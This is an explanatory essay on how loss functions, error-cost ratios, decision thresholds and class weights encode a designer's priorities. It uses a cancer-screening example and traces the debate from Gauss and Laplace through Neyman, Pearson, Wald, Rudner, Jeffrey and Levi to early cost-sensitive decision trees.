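# Loss functions, error costs and class weights as statements of a designer's priorities

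## What a loss function, a cost matrix and a decision threshold each decide

A loss function is a formula that assigns a penalty to each prediction given the true outcome. Most machine-learning systems learn by adjusting their internal numbers to reduce the average penalty over a set of past cases, the training set, as far as the method allows. Whoever picks the formula therefore also picks, knowingly or not, which mistakes training will do most to remove. A hospital, bank or court makes the same kind of judgement after training when it decides how high a predicted risk must be before anyone acts on it.

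Long before computers existed, statisticians argued about how much an error should count, and the same argument now arises in cancer screening, criminal justice, social media feeds and language models. The arithmetic behind it is simple enough to show with one example.

This section uses a hypothetical bowel cancer screening programme as an example. Participants post a stool sample to a laboratory, and the programme refers those with a worrying result for a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. The programme has records on 10,000 past participants, 100 of whom had cancer. It uses these records to train a model that estimates a new person's probability of cancer from their age, their sex and the amount of blood in their stool sample. The share of positive cases in a population is the base rate, which here is 1%. (The real rate is much lower, but round numbers make the arithmetic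 easier.) A false positive is a person without cancer whom the programme refers for an unnecessary colonoscopy. A false negative is a person with cancer whom the programme does not refer.

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of predicting a probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, from the decision problem of acting on it, such as whether to take an umbrella. A view about which errors matter can affect either step, through the loss formula, extra weight on some of the training examples, or the probability at which the programme starts to refer cases.

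### The training loss

Three loss functions are common. Squared error is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, where 1 means cancer and 0 means no cancer. The 0-1 loss depends only on the final yes or no, and is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right (the figures below assume a threshold of 0.5). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer.

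| Loss | Predicted 0.30, has cancer | Predicted 0.30, no cancer | Predicted 0.01, has cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0-1 loss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.20 | 0.36 | 4.61 |

If the model gives a patient with cancer a 0.30 probability of having it, that patient adds 0.49, 1 or 1.20 to the total, depending on the formula. Comparisons along a row are informative, but comparisons down a column mean little because the units differ. Squared error never exceeds 1, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty in the wrong answer. A designer who picks cross-entropy has therefore decided that a confident error is far worse than a hesitant one.

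None of the three loss functions distinguishes a missed cancer from a false alarm. A cancer patient at 0.30 and a healthy person at 0.70 receive the same penalty under each formula. Under the 0-1 loss, a model that calls all 10,000 participants healthy makes 100 mistakes. A model that refers 500 people and catches 80 of the 100 cancers makes 440, of which 420 are needless colonoscopies, so it scores more than four times worse. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, observed that ordinary classifiers tend to label everything negative when positives are around 1% of the data. They noted that this is often the right answer, provided that all errors have the same cost and new cases resemble the old ones.

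Squared error and cross-entropy are proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. If 30 out of 100 people with identical records have cancer, the best prediction for each of them is 0.30, but neither loss determines what to do about a 30% risk.

That only helps if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, 20% of the people to whom the model gives 0.2 should turn out to have cancer. A calibrated model can still be useless for choosing whom to refer. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the same score. In the screening programme, a score of 0.01 for all 10,000 people would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If the programme had trained its model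 on equal numbers of people with and without cancer, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real risk of about 0.01 among the people who post in their samples.

### The cost matrix and the threshold

A cost matrix is a table giving the cost of each prediction for each true class. Here is one for the screening programme, in units of one needless colonoscopy:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 10 |
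| Refer | 1 | 0 |

The costs can be measured in money or in other units, and Elkan (2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The cost ratio, here 10, is the number of false positives that someone considers as bad as one false negative.

The matrix and the probability together determine what to do. Write p for a person's probability of cancer, C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Referring this person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of referral is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending the person home is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is cheaper when

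(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Multiplying out the left side and collecting the terms in p gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), or

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the programme acts as if the person had cancer. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed cancer costs r times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). Equal costs give 0.5, a ratio of 10 gives 1/11 or about 0.09, and 99 gives 0.01.

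The assumption that correct decisions have zero cost is less restrictive than it looks. A person with cancer who gets a referral still has to go through the colonoscopy and the treatment. Suppose the cost matrix assigns 2 to this outcome and 12 to a missed cancer. The choice for a person with cancer depends on the difference, 10, so subtracting 2 from both entries in the cancer column changes no decision. Ling and Sheng show that any two-class cost matrix can be reduced in this way to one with zeros for correct decisions.

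Here are five people from the programme under two cost ratios:

| Person | Probability of cancer | Expected cost of sending home (ratio 10) | Expected cost of referring (ratio 10) | Action at ratio 1 | Action at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 | refer | refer |
| B | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | send home | refer |
| C | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.88 | send home | refer |
| D | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.96 | send home | send home |
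| E | 0.004 | 0.04 | 1.00 | send home | send home |

The last two columns use the same model and the same people. At a ratio of 99, D would have a colonoscopy too. Person C is very probably healthy, but at a ratio of 10 the programme should still refer C. It can be best to act as if one class were true even when another is more probable, which Elkan treats as the essence of the subject. For example, a bank may be right to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

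Which of the two rules is better depends on how much a missed cancer counts relative to a needless colonoscopy, and no further data about the five people could settle that. If the probabilities are calibrated, the rule with a threshold of 0.5 produces on average 0.40 needless colonoscopies and 0.46 missed cancers among these five people, while the rule with a threshold of 0.09 produces 1.98 and 0.04. If a missed cancer counts as much as ten needless colonoscopies, the weighted totals are 5.04 for the higher threshold and 2.42 for the lower, so the lower threshold is better. If the two errors count equally, the totals are 0.86 and 2.02, and the higher threshold is better.

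The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) calls this number an exchange rate and describes it as a clinical judgement. The same authors later proposed, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, labelling the threshold axis of decision curve charts "preference".

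Calculating a threshold from error costs requires calibrated probabilities, and the penalty for lacking them can be large. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured this penalty on models that could either act on a request automatically or send it for review. A wrong action cost as much as ten reviews, which puts the threshold at a confidence of 0.9. For a well-calibrated model, the formula's threshold cost 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 of a threshold tuned on data. For a poorly calibrated model, it cost 0.99, barely better than reviewing everything, and 0.79 after the probabilities were corrected. Tuning on data can also be unreliable. When a wrong action cost as much as a hundred reviews, the tuned threshold depended on a handful of errors, and for one model it cost 0.90 reviews per item, compared with 0.59 for the formula.

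### Class weights

Designers can also apply the cost ratio during training, by using class weights. A class weight multiplies the training loss of every example in one class. If each cancer case has a weight of 10, an error on one person with cancer adds as much to the total loss as the same error on ten people with cancer would without the weight.

The effect is easy to work out for cross-entropy. Consider a group with identical records, a share q of whom have cancer. With a weight w on the cancer cases, the average loss from predicting p for all of them is

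−w × q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

and this is smallest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With no weighting (w = 1), the best prediction is q, the true share. With w = 10 and q = 1/11, it is 0.5. So a weighted model with the usual cut at 0.5 leads to the same referrals as an unweighted model with a cut at 1/11 (about 0.09), as long as both fit the data perfectly. Elkan proved a general version of this for training sets with altered proportions of the two classes. People often delete or duplicate examples instead of weighting them. Keeping every cancer case and a random tenth of the healthy people has the same effect as a weight of 10.

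Unlike changing the threshold, weighting changes the scores themselves. The weighted model gives person C a score of 0.58 instead of 0.12. The higher score is no longer the chance of cancer, and a doctor who reads it that way will badly frighten the patient. Applying the 0.09 threshold to the weighted scores also counts the cost ratio twice. The programme then refers people once their true risk reaches about 0.01, as if one missed cancer were as bad as a hundred needless colonoscopies.

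### A threshold that moved

England's bowel screening programme is changing its referral threshold but keeping the same test, a home kit called the faecal immunochemical test that measures blood in a stool sample. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced that the threshold would fall from 120 micrograms per gram to 80. The health service expects this to raise referrals from 2 to about 3 in every 100 participants. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), Scotland had always used 80 and Wales had already moved to it, but Northern Ireland still used 120, so a reading of 100 led to a referral in Scotland but not in Northern Ireland.

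The announcement gave no cost ratio, but a rough one can be calculated from the forecasts behind it. Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, estimated that 78,522 people a year would attend follow-up at the old threshold, with 6,292 cancers found, and 106,863 at the new one, with 6,955 found. That is 28,341 more people for 663 more cancers, or about 42 people without cancer for each extra case. If only cancers count, the change is justified only if missing a cancer is at least as bad as 42 follow-up examinations that find none. But the ratio depends heavily on what counts as a positive. The lower threshold should also find 2,017 more high-risk polyps, growths that can become cancer, and including them reduces the figure to about 10.

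The ratio is rough for other reasons too. The threshold is a level of blood, not a probability, so the ratio comes from averages over everyone between 80 and 120. The estimates of how many cancers a lower threshold would catch are based on a pilot with only 73 cancers. Capacity also helped set the threshold, so a cost ratio inferred from it can reflect a shortage of specialists as much as anyone's view of harm. Cancer Research UK reports that the National Screening Committee considers 20 the optimal threshold and recommends working towards it as capacity for colonoscopy and pathology allows. On Whyte and Sun's figures, a threshold of 20 would send 301,425 people a year to follow-up, nearly four times as many as 120. Modelling in *New pathways could improve bowel screening programme*, a summary from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, suggests that a threshold of 120 misses 51%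 of bowel cancers and that 20 would find 82%.

### Choosing without knowing it

The English programme made its choice in public. A team that trains a model with plain cross-entropy, adds no weights and leaves the threshold at 0.5 has also made a choice, by setting the cost ratio to 1. In cancer screening, that ratio would count a missed cancer as no worse than a needless colonoscopy. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes the software's default threshold of 0.5 as "most likely not optimal".

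The base rate cannot replace a judgement about how costly each kind of error is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) finds no principled reason to estimate the cost ratio from the base rate, since rare outcomes are often the more costly ones.

Still, a threshold of 0.5 looks neutral, and even careful researchers call it that. In *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of how to tell whether a wound carries the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA, the researchers fixed 0.50 in advance as a "neutral" reference point. They also wrote that it weights false positives and false negatives equally and is not an optimal clinical boundary, but people can use a default without stating any of this. If a two-class system acts on calibrated probabilities, an outsider can work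 out its cost ratio from its threshold. The history of the subject is about who chose that ratio and whether they knew they were choosing it.

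## How statisticians and philosophers made the cost of error explicit, 1821 to 1960

In 1805 the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published a way to reconcile conflicting observations of comets. His method of least squares picks the orbit that minimises the sum of the squared differences between calculated and observed positions. Legendre offered no justification for the squares, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gauss, Carl Friedrich*. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who said he had used the method since 1795, published his own account in 1809. In it he tied the squares to one law of error, the bell-shaped normal curve, but *How Ordinary Elimination Became Gaussian Elimination* (2009) reports that he also hinted that the only reason to minimise squares was convenience.

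### Gauss, Laplace and the price of a large error

Gauss gave a different argument in the *Theoria combinationis*. The online bibliography *Carl Friedrich Gauss* dates the first part of this memoir to 15 February 1821. He compared estimating a quantity from imperfect observations to a game in which the player can lose but never win. Every error is a loss, whether it is too high or too low, and the player wants the smallest average loss. Gauss wrote that there is no mathematical way to decide how large a loss to assign to an error of a given size, and that the choice is partly arbitrary. The loss could not equal the error itself, because errors below the truth would then count as gains. Of the many functions that are never negative, he chose the square because it was the simplest.

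Pierre-Simon Laplace had measured the loss by the absolute size of the error. Gauss replied that this was no less arbitrary than his own choice, the square of the error. Under Laplace's measure, an error of 2 counts as much as two errors of 1, while under Gauss's it counts twice as much as the two together. Gauss said that no proof could decide between the two measures, and he defended the square because it made the mathematics far easier.

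The choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose five sightings of the same star give readings of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 54, and an astronomer wants the single estimate with the smallest total loss:

| Estimate | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (the median) | 46 | 1,770 |
| 20 (the mean) | 68 | 1,450 |

The median, 12, gives the lowest total absolute error, and the mean, 20, gives the lowest total squared error. Raising an estimate by a small step increases the absolute error by that step for every reading below the estimate and reduces it by the same amount for every reading above. The total therefore stops falling once there are as many readings on one side as on the other, however far away they are. Distance does affect squared error, and its total is smallest where the differences above and below the estimate cancel out, which is the definition of the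 mean. If the extreme reading were 104 instead of 54, the mean would rise to 30 and the median would still be 12.

An astronomer who suspects someone misread the dial will prefer 12. But if the five numbers are an observatory's monthly repair bills, the observatory needs to set aside 20 a month, because a budget of 12 would soon run out. Similarly, when a model is trained to predict a quantity, squared error pushes its predictions towards the mean of similar past cases and absolute error pushes them towards the median.

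Gauss had been less tolerant in two letters to the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers, written in 1807 and 1812. He rejected a method that minimises the sum of absolute differences, saying that it contradicted the principles of probability. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) quotes both letters. Gauss thought the method was Laplace's, but it came from the eighteenth-century astronomer Roger Boscovich. Nathaniel Bowditch, who translated Laplace into English, preferred Boscovich's method because one wild reading could not change the result much.

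In practice Gauss and Laplace usually arrived at the same estimates. If errors follow the normal curve, the average absolute error is always about 0.80 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, so whatever reduces one reduces the other. Laplace assumed large numbers of observations, whose combined error is close to normal, so he could start from absolute error and arrive at least squares. Gauss's 1821 argument didn't need that assumption. But when errors are lopsided or include a few huge ones, as in the example, the choice of loss affects the estimate.

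Neither loss determines how sure anyone should be before relying on a result. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) describes two schools, one following Gauss and the other Laplace, that published different tables for the normal curve. In 1816 Gauss's disciple Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel worked with the probable error, the size that half of all errors exceed. Joseph Fourier, expounding Laplace's theory in 1826, wanted limits within which one could be practically certain. A normal error exceeds about four standard deviations only once in 20,000 times, for example, but whether that is safe enough depends on the consequences of such an error.

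### Neyman and Pearson's two errors

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson, a British statistician, discussed the consequences of error directly in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Anyone who tests a hypothesis can make two kinds of error, rejecting it when it is true or accepting it when it is false. Neyman and Pearson used the example of a criminal trial, and wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on matters such as whether the punishment is death or a fine, and how dangerous the released criminals would be. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

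Their procedure limits the rate of one error and then makes the other as rare as possible. For example, a hypothetical factory tests each batch of a drug for a toxic contaminant. The hypothesis is that the batch is clean, so a false positive means discarding a clean batch and a false negative means selling a contaminated one. Readings average 0 for clean batches and 2 for contaminated ones, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The factory will tolerate discarding 5% of its clean batches and must decide which readings should lead it to discard a batch.

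Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule in general depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading for a contaminated batch divided by its probability for a clean one. The factory should discard batches at the readings with the highest ratios and work down until it has used up its 5% allowance. This catches the most contaminated batches because the readings with the highest ratios catch the most for the allowance they use. In this example the ratio at a reading x is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best rule is to discard every batch that reads above a single cut-off.

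| Clean batches discarded | Cut-off | Contaminated batches sold | Implied cost ratio if half of batches are contaminated | Implied cost ratio if 1% are contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 24% | 0.57 | 56 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 36% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 63% | 0.07 | 7 |

The last two columns go beyond Neyman and Pearson, who did not assign costs to errors, by showing the cost ratio at which each cut-off gives the lowest expected cost. At the best cut-off, the expected costs of selling and discarding are equal. If a share b of batches is contaminated and the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is k, the cost ratio is therefore (1 − b) / (b × k). At a cut-off of 1.64, k is about 3.63.

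So the view of harm implied by a 5% cap depends on how common contamination is. If 1% of a factory's batches are contaminated, the cap implies that selling a contaminated batch is 27 times as bad as discarding a clean one. If half are contaminated, the same cap implies that selling a contaminated batch is less bad than discarding a clean one.

It also matters which error is capped. If the factory had insisted on selling at most 1% of its contaminated batches, it would have had to discard 63% of the clean ones. In his 1950 textbook, Neyman called the question of which error is more important to avoid "a subjective matter", a passage the philosopher Richard Rudner quoted in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner also quoted a textbook in which A. C. Rosander listed three common levels, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and said there was nothing sacred about them. Investigators could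 choose the balance, as Neyman and Pearson had intended, but many adopted a customary level.

### Wald's loss function

In *Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses* (1939), Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University in New York, asked investigators to begin by stating how bad each possible error would be, rather than by limiting how often errors could occur. He called this statement of severity a weight function, and statisticians now call it a loss function. Wald wrote that choosing it was not a mathematical or statistical question, because the importance of an error depends on the purpose of the investigation. His theory covered estimation as well as testing, so Gauss's squared error became one possible loss among many. He developed the theory further in a 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*.

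Wald judged a rule by its risk, the average loss it would produce if a particular state of the world were the true one. Suppose the drug factory sets the loss at 1 for discarding a clean batch and 20 for selling a contaminated one. Here are six rules it could follow:

| Rule | Risk if the batch is clean | Risk if it is contaminated | Larger of the two | Average if 1% are contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
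| Sell everything | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Discard above 2.33 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.14 |
| Discard above 1.64 | 0.05 | 7.2 | 7.2 | **0.12** |
| Discard above 1.28 | 0.10 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.15 |
| Discard above 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 | **0.49** | 0.49 |
| Discard everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

A Bayes rule has the lowest average risk, given the probability of each state. If the factory knows that 1% of its batches are contaminated, the Bayes choice from this list is the cut-off of 1.64. A minimax rule has the lowest worst-case risk and can be found without those probabilities. For the factory, it is a cut-off of 0.03, which discards almost half of the clean batches.

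Wald wanted a minimax rule because investigators often do not know the probabilities that a Bayes rule requires. But he also proved that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule is the Bayes rule for the least favourable probabilities. In this example, the least favourable base rate is about 26% of batches contaminated, so a manager who follows the minimax rule acts exactly like someone who believes that rate, even though the manager never states one.

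In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the Princeton philosopher Jeffrey (1956) called minimax the counsel of extreme pessimism. The least favourable probabilities depend on what the investigator dislikes, so using them as a general policy means acting as if nature knew about human preferences and worked against them. Wald had already admitted that nature does not want to maximise anyone's losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since nobody knows its choice. Jeffrey conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise, and said that an account of when it is wise was missing.

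If 1% of the factory's batches are contaminated, the minimax rule costs four times as much as the cut-off of 1.64. But if the true share is 26%, the cut-off of 1.64 costs 1.90 per batch, while the minimax rule still costs 0.49. A factory with years of records has little reason to use minimax, but one that has just changed its supplier might have more reason to.

### A loss that is deliberately lopsided

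Wald's theory allowed any loss, but squared error remained the standard choice for estimating quantities, and it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. In *A Bayesian Approach to Real Estate Assessment* (1975), the American economist Hal Varian worked on a case where equal penalties are clearly wrong. An assessor estimates the value of each house so that the local government can tax it. If the estimate is too low, the government loses revenue roughly in proportion to the shortfall. If it is too high, the owner can complain, appeal and go to court, and the cost of handling the dispute rises much faster than the size of the error.

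Write d for the assessed value minus the true value. Varian's loss is

L(d) = b × (e^(ad) − ad − 1)

where b is positive and only sets the units, and a determines how lopsided the loss is. When a is positive, the exponential term takes over for large overestimates. For large underestimates it shrinks to almost nothing and leaves something close to a straight line. Hence the name LINEX, for linear-exponential.

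If a and b are both 1 and d is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, an assessment that is $30,000 too high has a loss of 16.1, while one that is $30,000 too low has a loss of 2.05, about an eighth as much. For errors of $1,000, the two losses differ by only 7%, so LINEX behaves like squared error when errors are small.

An assessor who uses this loss should aim below the expected value. If the assessor's uncertainty about a house's value follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the best assessment is m − a × s²/2. With a mean of $300,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, the best assessment is $280,000. For an unusual house with the same mean but a standard deviation of $30,000, it is $255,000.

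The owner of the unusual house therefore pays less tax only because the house is harder to value. Whether that is fair is a separate question from whether it saves the government money. The formula covers only the costs someone chose to include, and a homeowner, a tax office and a school that depends on the tax might each want a different value of a.

### Rudner's argument

By the 1950s statisticians had accepted that tests, at least in factories, involve a judgement about how serious errors are. Rudner argued that the same is true of all science. He credited C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff and Wald with having touched on the idea.

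Others had already said that scientists make value judgements, for example when they choose which problem to study. Rudner thought this a weak argument, because an opponent can reply that the choice of problem comes before the science begins. He wanted to show that value judgements are part of the scientific method itself. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
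2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We would demand much more confidence before accepting the claim about the drug, because a mistake could kill people.

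The threshold formula from cancer screening gives the probability required in each case. If wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.999. If wrongly accepting the buckles is 4 times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold is 0.8. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously put the question that way.

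He claimed that any adequate account of the scientific method has to include a judgement about ethical costs, and that scientists who make this judgement unconsciously leave part of their method uncontrolled. He did not claim that every scientist knowingly weighs these costs, which is a question for psychology and sociology.

The second premise is hard to dispute and the third follows from it. In supporting the fourth, Rudner misread the 5% significance level. It limits how often a scientist rejects a hypothesis when it is true, but he took it to mean that the scientist will be wrong one time in twenty. In the drug factory, where 1% of batches are contaminated, a cut-off of 1.64 means that about 89% of the discarded batches are clean. The mistake barely weakens the argument, which needs only the fact that someone has to pick a level, and if anything it shows how easily people misunderstand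 the risk they are choosing.

A more serious worry is that values will distort science. *Inductive Risk*, a recent defence of value-neutral science, argues that letting social values into scientific inference leads to wishful thinking and can end debates too early. (Inductive risk is the philosophers' term for the risk of error in going from evidence to a conclusion.) The charge of wishful thinking does not fit Rudner's argument, because he did not let costs change the evidence. In the factory example, the loss of 20 moves the cut-off but changes none of the readings. The damage to consensus is harder to dismiss, because two scientists with identical evidence and different views about harm could accept opposite hypotheses, and a reader who sees only their conclusions would not know why.

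### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey denied the first premise. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave it to others to decide what to do.

Jeffrey's main example was a polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample and finds no active virus, which makes it probable that the whole lot is safe. Rudner would say that whether this is probable enough to accept the hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey pointed out that the hypothesis does not specify how the vaccine will be used. A doctor might want to give it to a child, and a vet to a monkey. Suppose the doctor needs a probability of 0.999, the vet needs 0.9, and the evidence supports 0.97. If the laboratory accepts the hypothesis, the doctor gives a child a vaccine that is too risky. If it rejects the hypothesis, the vet gives up a vaccine that is good enough. If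 it reports the probability of 0.97 instead, both can decide correctly.

Using the strictest standard anyone might need would not help, because that standard would be wrong for everybody else. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people use for so many purposes that there is no single loss from accepting one by mistake. Jeffrey applied the same objection to Wald. A Bayes or minimax rule can identify the best hypothesis to act on in one choice, but a different hypothesis may be best in another.

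Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also acknowledged that his view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, would be very hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like ordinary science, where books on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

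Rudner's reply has some force in the drug factory. A chemist who gets a reading of 1.64 and believes that 1% of batches are contaminated will report a 3.5% probability of contamination. If the true share is 2%, the probability should be 6.9%. At some point the chemist has to stop checking the base rate, the shape of the curve and the instrument, and how much checking is enough depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong figure would be. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca 2021) extends the argument to the construction of classifiers and cites other philosophers who took it up after Rudner. Heather Douglas and Daniel Steel argued that probabilities depend on prior decisions to accept data, methods and background assumptions. Eric Winsberg made a similar case about climate models, and Wendy Parker replied that he exaggerates how much social values influence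 estimates of uncertainty.

Still, the doctor has more say when the chemist reports a range of risk than when the chemist reports only that the batch passed. Given a range from 3.5% to 6.9%, a doctor who needs the risk to be below 0.1% will reject the batch at either end. If the chemist reports only a pass, the doctor can apply only the chemist's standard. Jeffrey's advice therefore moves most of the value judgement to the person who has to live with the result, even if some of it stays in the laboratory. Machine-learning researchers have a technical version of this dispute, over whether error costs belong in training or only in the decision made afterwards.

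### Levi and the difference between believing and acting

Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, thought both men had tied acceptance too closely to action. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), he agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but argued that accepting a hypothesis means believing it is true, which is different from acting on it. A doctor can believe a vaccine is safe and still hold it back because the remaining chance of harm, though small, is too high. A vet can give the vaccine to a monkey without a definite belief about whether it is safe.

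Levi argued that shared standards of inference should determine how much evidence is enough for belief, and that scientists commit themselves to these standards when they seek the truth. The standards require every scientist to treat mistakes as equally serious, regardless of their personal views about the people, animals or products affected. This commitment is itself a value judgement, but scientists who make it do not need to make further ethical judgements about each hypothesis.

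This explains why textbooks state laws without probabilities, which Jeffrey admitted he could not explain. It also removes the threat to consensus, because two scientists with the same evidence and the same standards should accept the same hypotheses.

But the standards still have to include a weight for error. A scientist could avoid every false belief by believing nothing, so anyone who wants answers must decide how much risk of error an answer is worth. (In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow had used a similar trade-off to work out when a character-reading machine should decline to answer.) Levi's weighting is in terms of truth and ignorance rather than lives and money, but it is still a cost ratio. Scientists also do not agree on one standard in practice. Particle physicists wait for five standard deviations before they claim a discovery, while psychologists have long published results at about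 two. Levi could reply that physicists search through far more data and so need a stricter test to be equally safe from error. That may explain part of the gap, but it does not show where the common standard should be.

Separating belief from action is also hard when other people act on what scientists say they believe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends a stronger version for scientists who advise governments. She argues partly from the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, and partly from the difference between private and public decisions. A toxicologist who tells a regulator that a drug is safe may only mean to report a belief that meets the standards of toxicology. The regulator will probably take the statement as a reason to approve the drug, unless the toxicologist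 also gives the probability that the drug is unsafe.

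## How cost-sensitive classification became a field, 1984 to 2003

Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Early programs that learned to classify from examples often reported only a class, and their designers mostly judged them by how many mistakes they made, regardless of how serious each mistake was. An early exception was CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method that Leo Breiman and three colleagues described in a 1984 book.

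### Costs disguised as base rates

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loan applicant has savings, until each group is mostly one class. At each step, CART picks the question that leaves the least mixed groups. It usually measures mixing with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A group of only defaulters scores 0, and an even mix of defaulters and repayers scores 0.5.

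Adding costs by multiplying each possible confusion in the index by its cost does not change the tree's questions when there are only two classes. If p is the share of defaulters in a group, the index becomes (C_FP + C_FN) × p × (1 − p). The costs appear only as a sum that multiplies the whole index, so a lender who fears defaulters gets the same questions as one who fears turning away good customers. Therneau and Atkinson (2019) cover this method and an alternative, altered priors, in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, a manual for a version of CART in the statistical language R.

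Altered priors change the class shares instead. Suppose 30% of a lender's past borrowers defaulted, and lending to a defaulter is five times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. Multiplying each share by its cost gives 1.5 for defaulters and 0.7 for repayers, so CART grows the tree as if 68% of borrowers had defaulted. A group of 10 defaulters and 50 repayers, which has a Gini index of 0.28, now counts as 50 against 50, which has the highest possible index. A question that separates the two therefore scores much higher.

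With three classes, the method loses information. Test code from the R Project uses classes that make up 20%, 30% and 50% of cases. To make its cost matrix concrete, suppose the classes are the conditions of patients who arrive at a hospital with chest pain:

| True condition | Share | Cost if called lung infection | Cost if called heart attack | Cost if called indigestion | Altered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
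| Lung infection | 20% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 19% |
| Heart attack | 30% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 57% |
| Indigestion | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24% |

Each altered share is the original share times the total cost in its row, rescaled so that the three shares add up to 100%. Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is three times as bad as mistaking it for a lung infection, but the calculation uses only the total cost of 8.

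Such a matrix is easy to get the wrong way round. According to release notes on R-universe, a site that distributes R software, the R program had been calculating altered priors with the rows and columns swapped. In the hospital example, the swap would cut the altered share of heart attacks from 57% to 16% and raise that of indigestion to 73%. The error had limited effect because the program still used the correct costs to evaluate each question after choosing it. In the developers' small test, the early questions stayed the same.

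### The price of information

In the 1990s, researchers began to study costs in their own right. Some focused on the cost of tests. A doctor pays for every blood test, so a decision tree that needs fewer of them may be worth some loss of accuracy. In *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* (2000), the computer scientist Peter Turney pointed out that before his own 1995 paper, every study of test costs in this literature had ignored the cost of a wrong answer. Whether a test is worth buying depends on that cost. A $50 test is never worth it if the worst possible mistake costs $40, but even a slightly informative one may be if a mistake costs $40,000.

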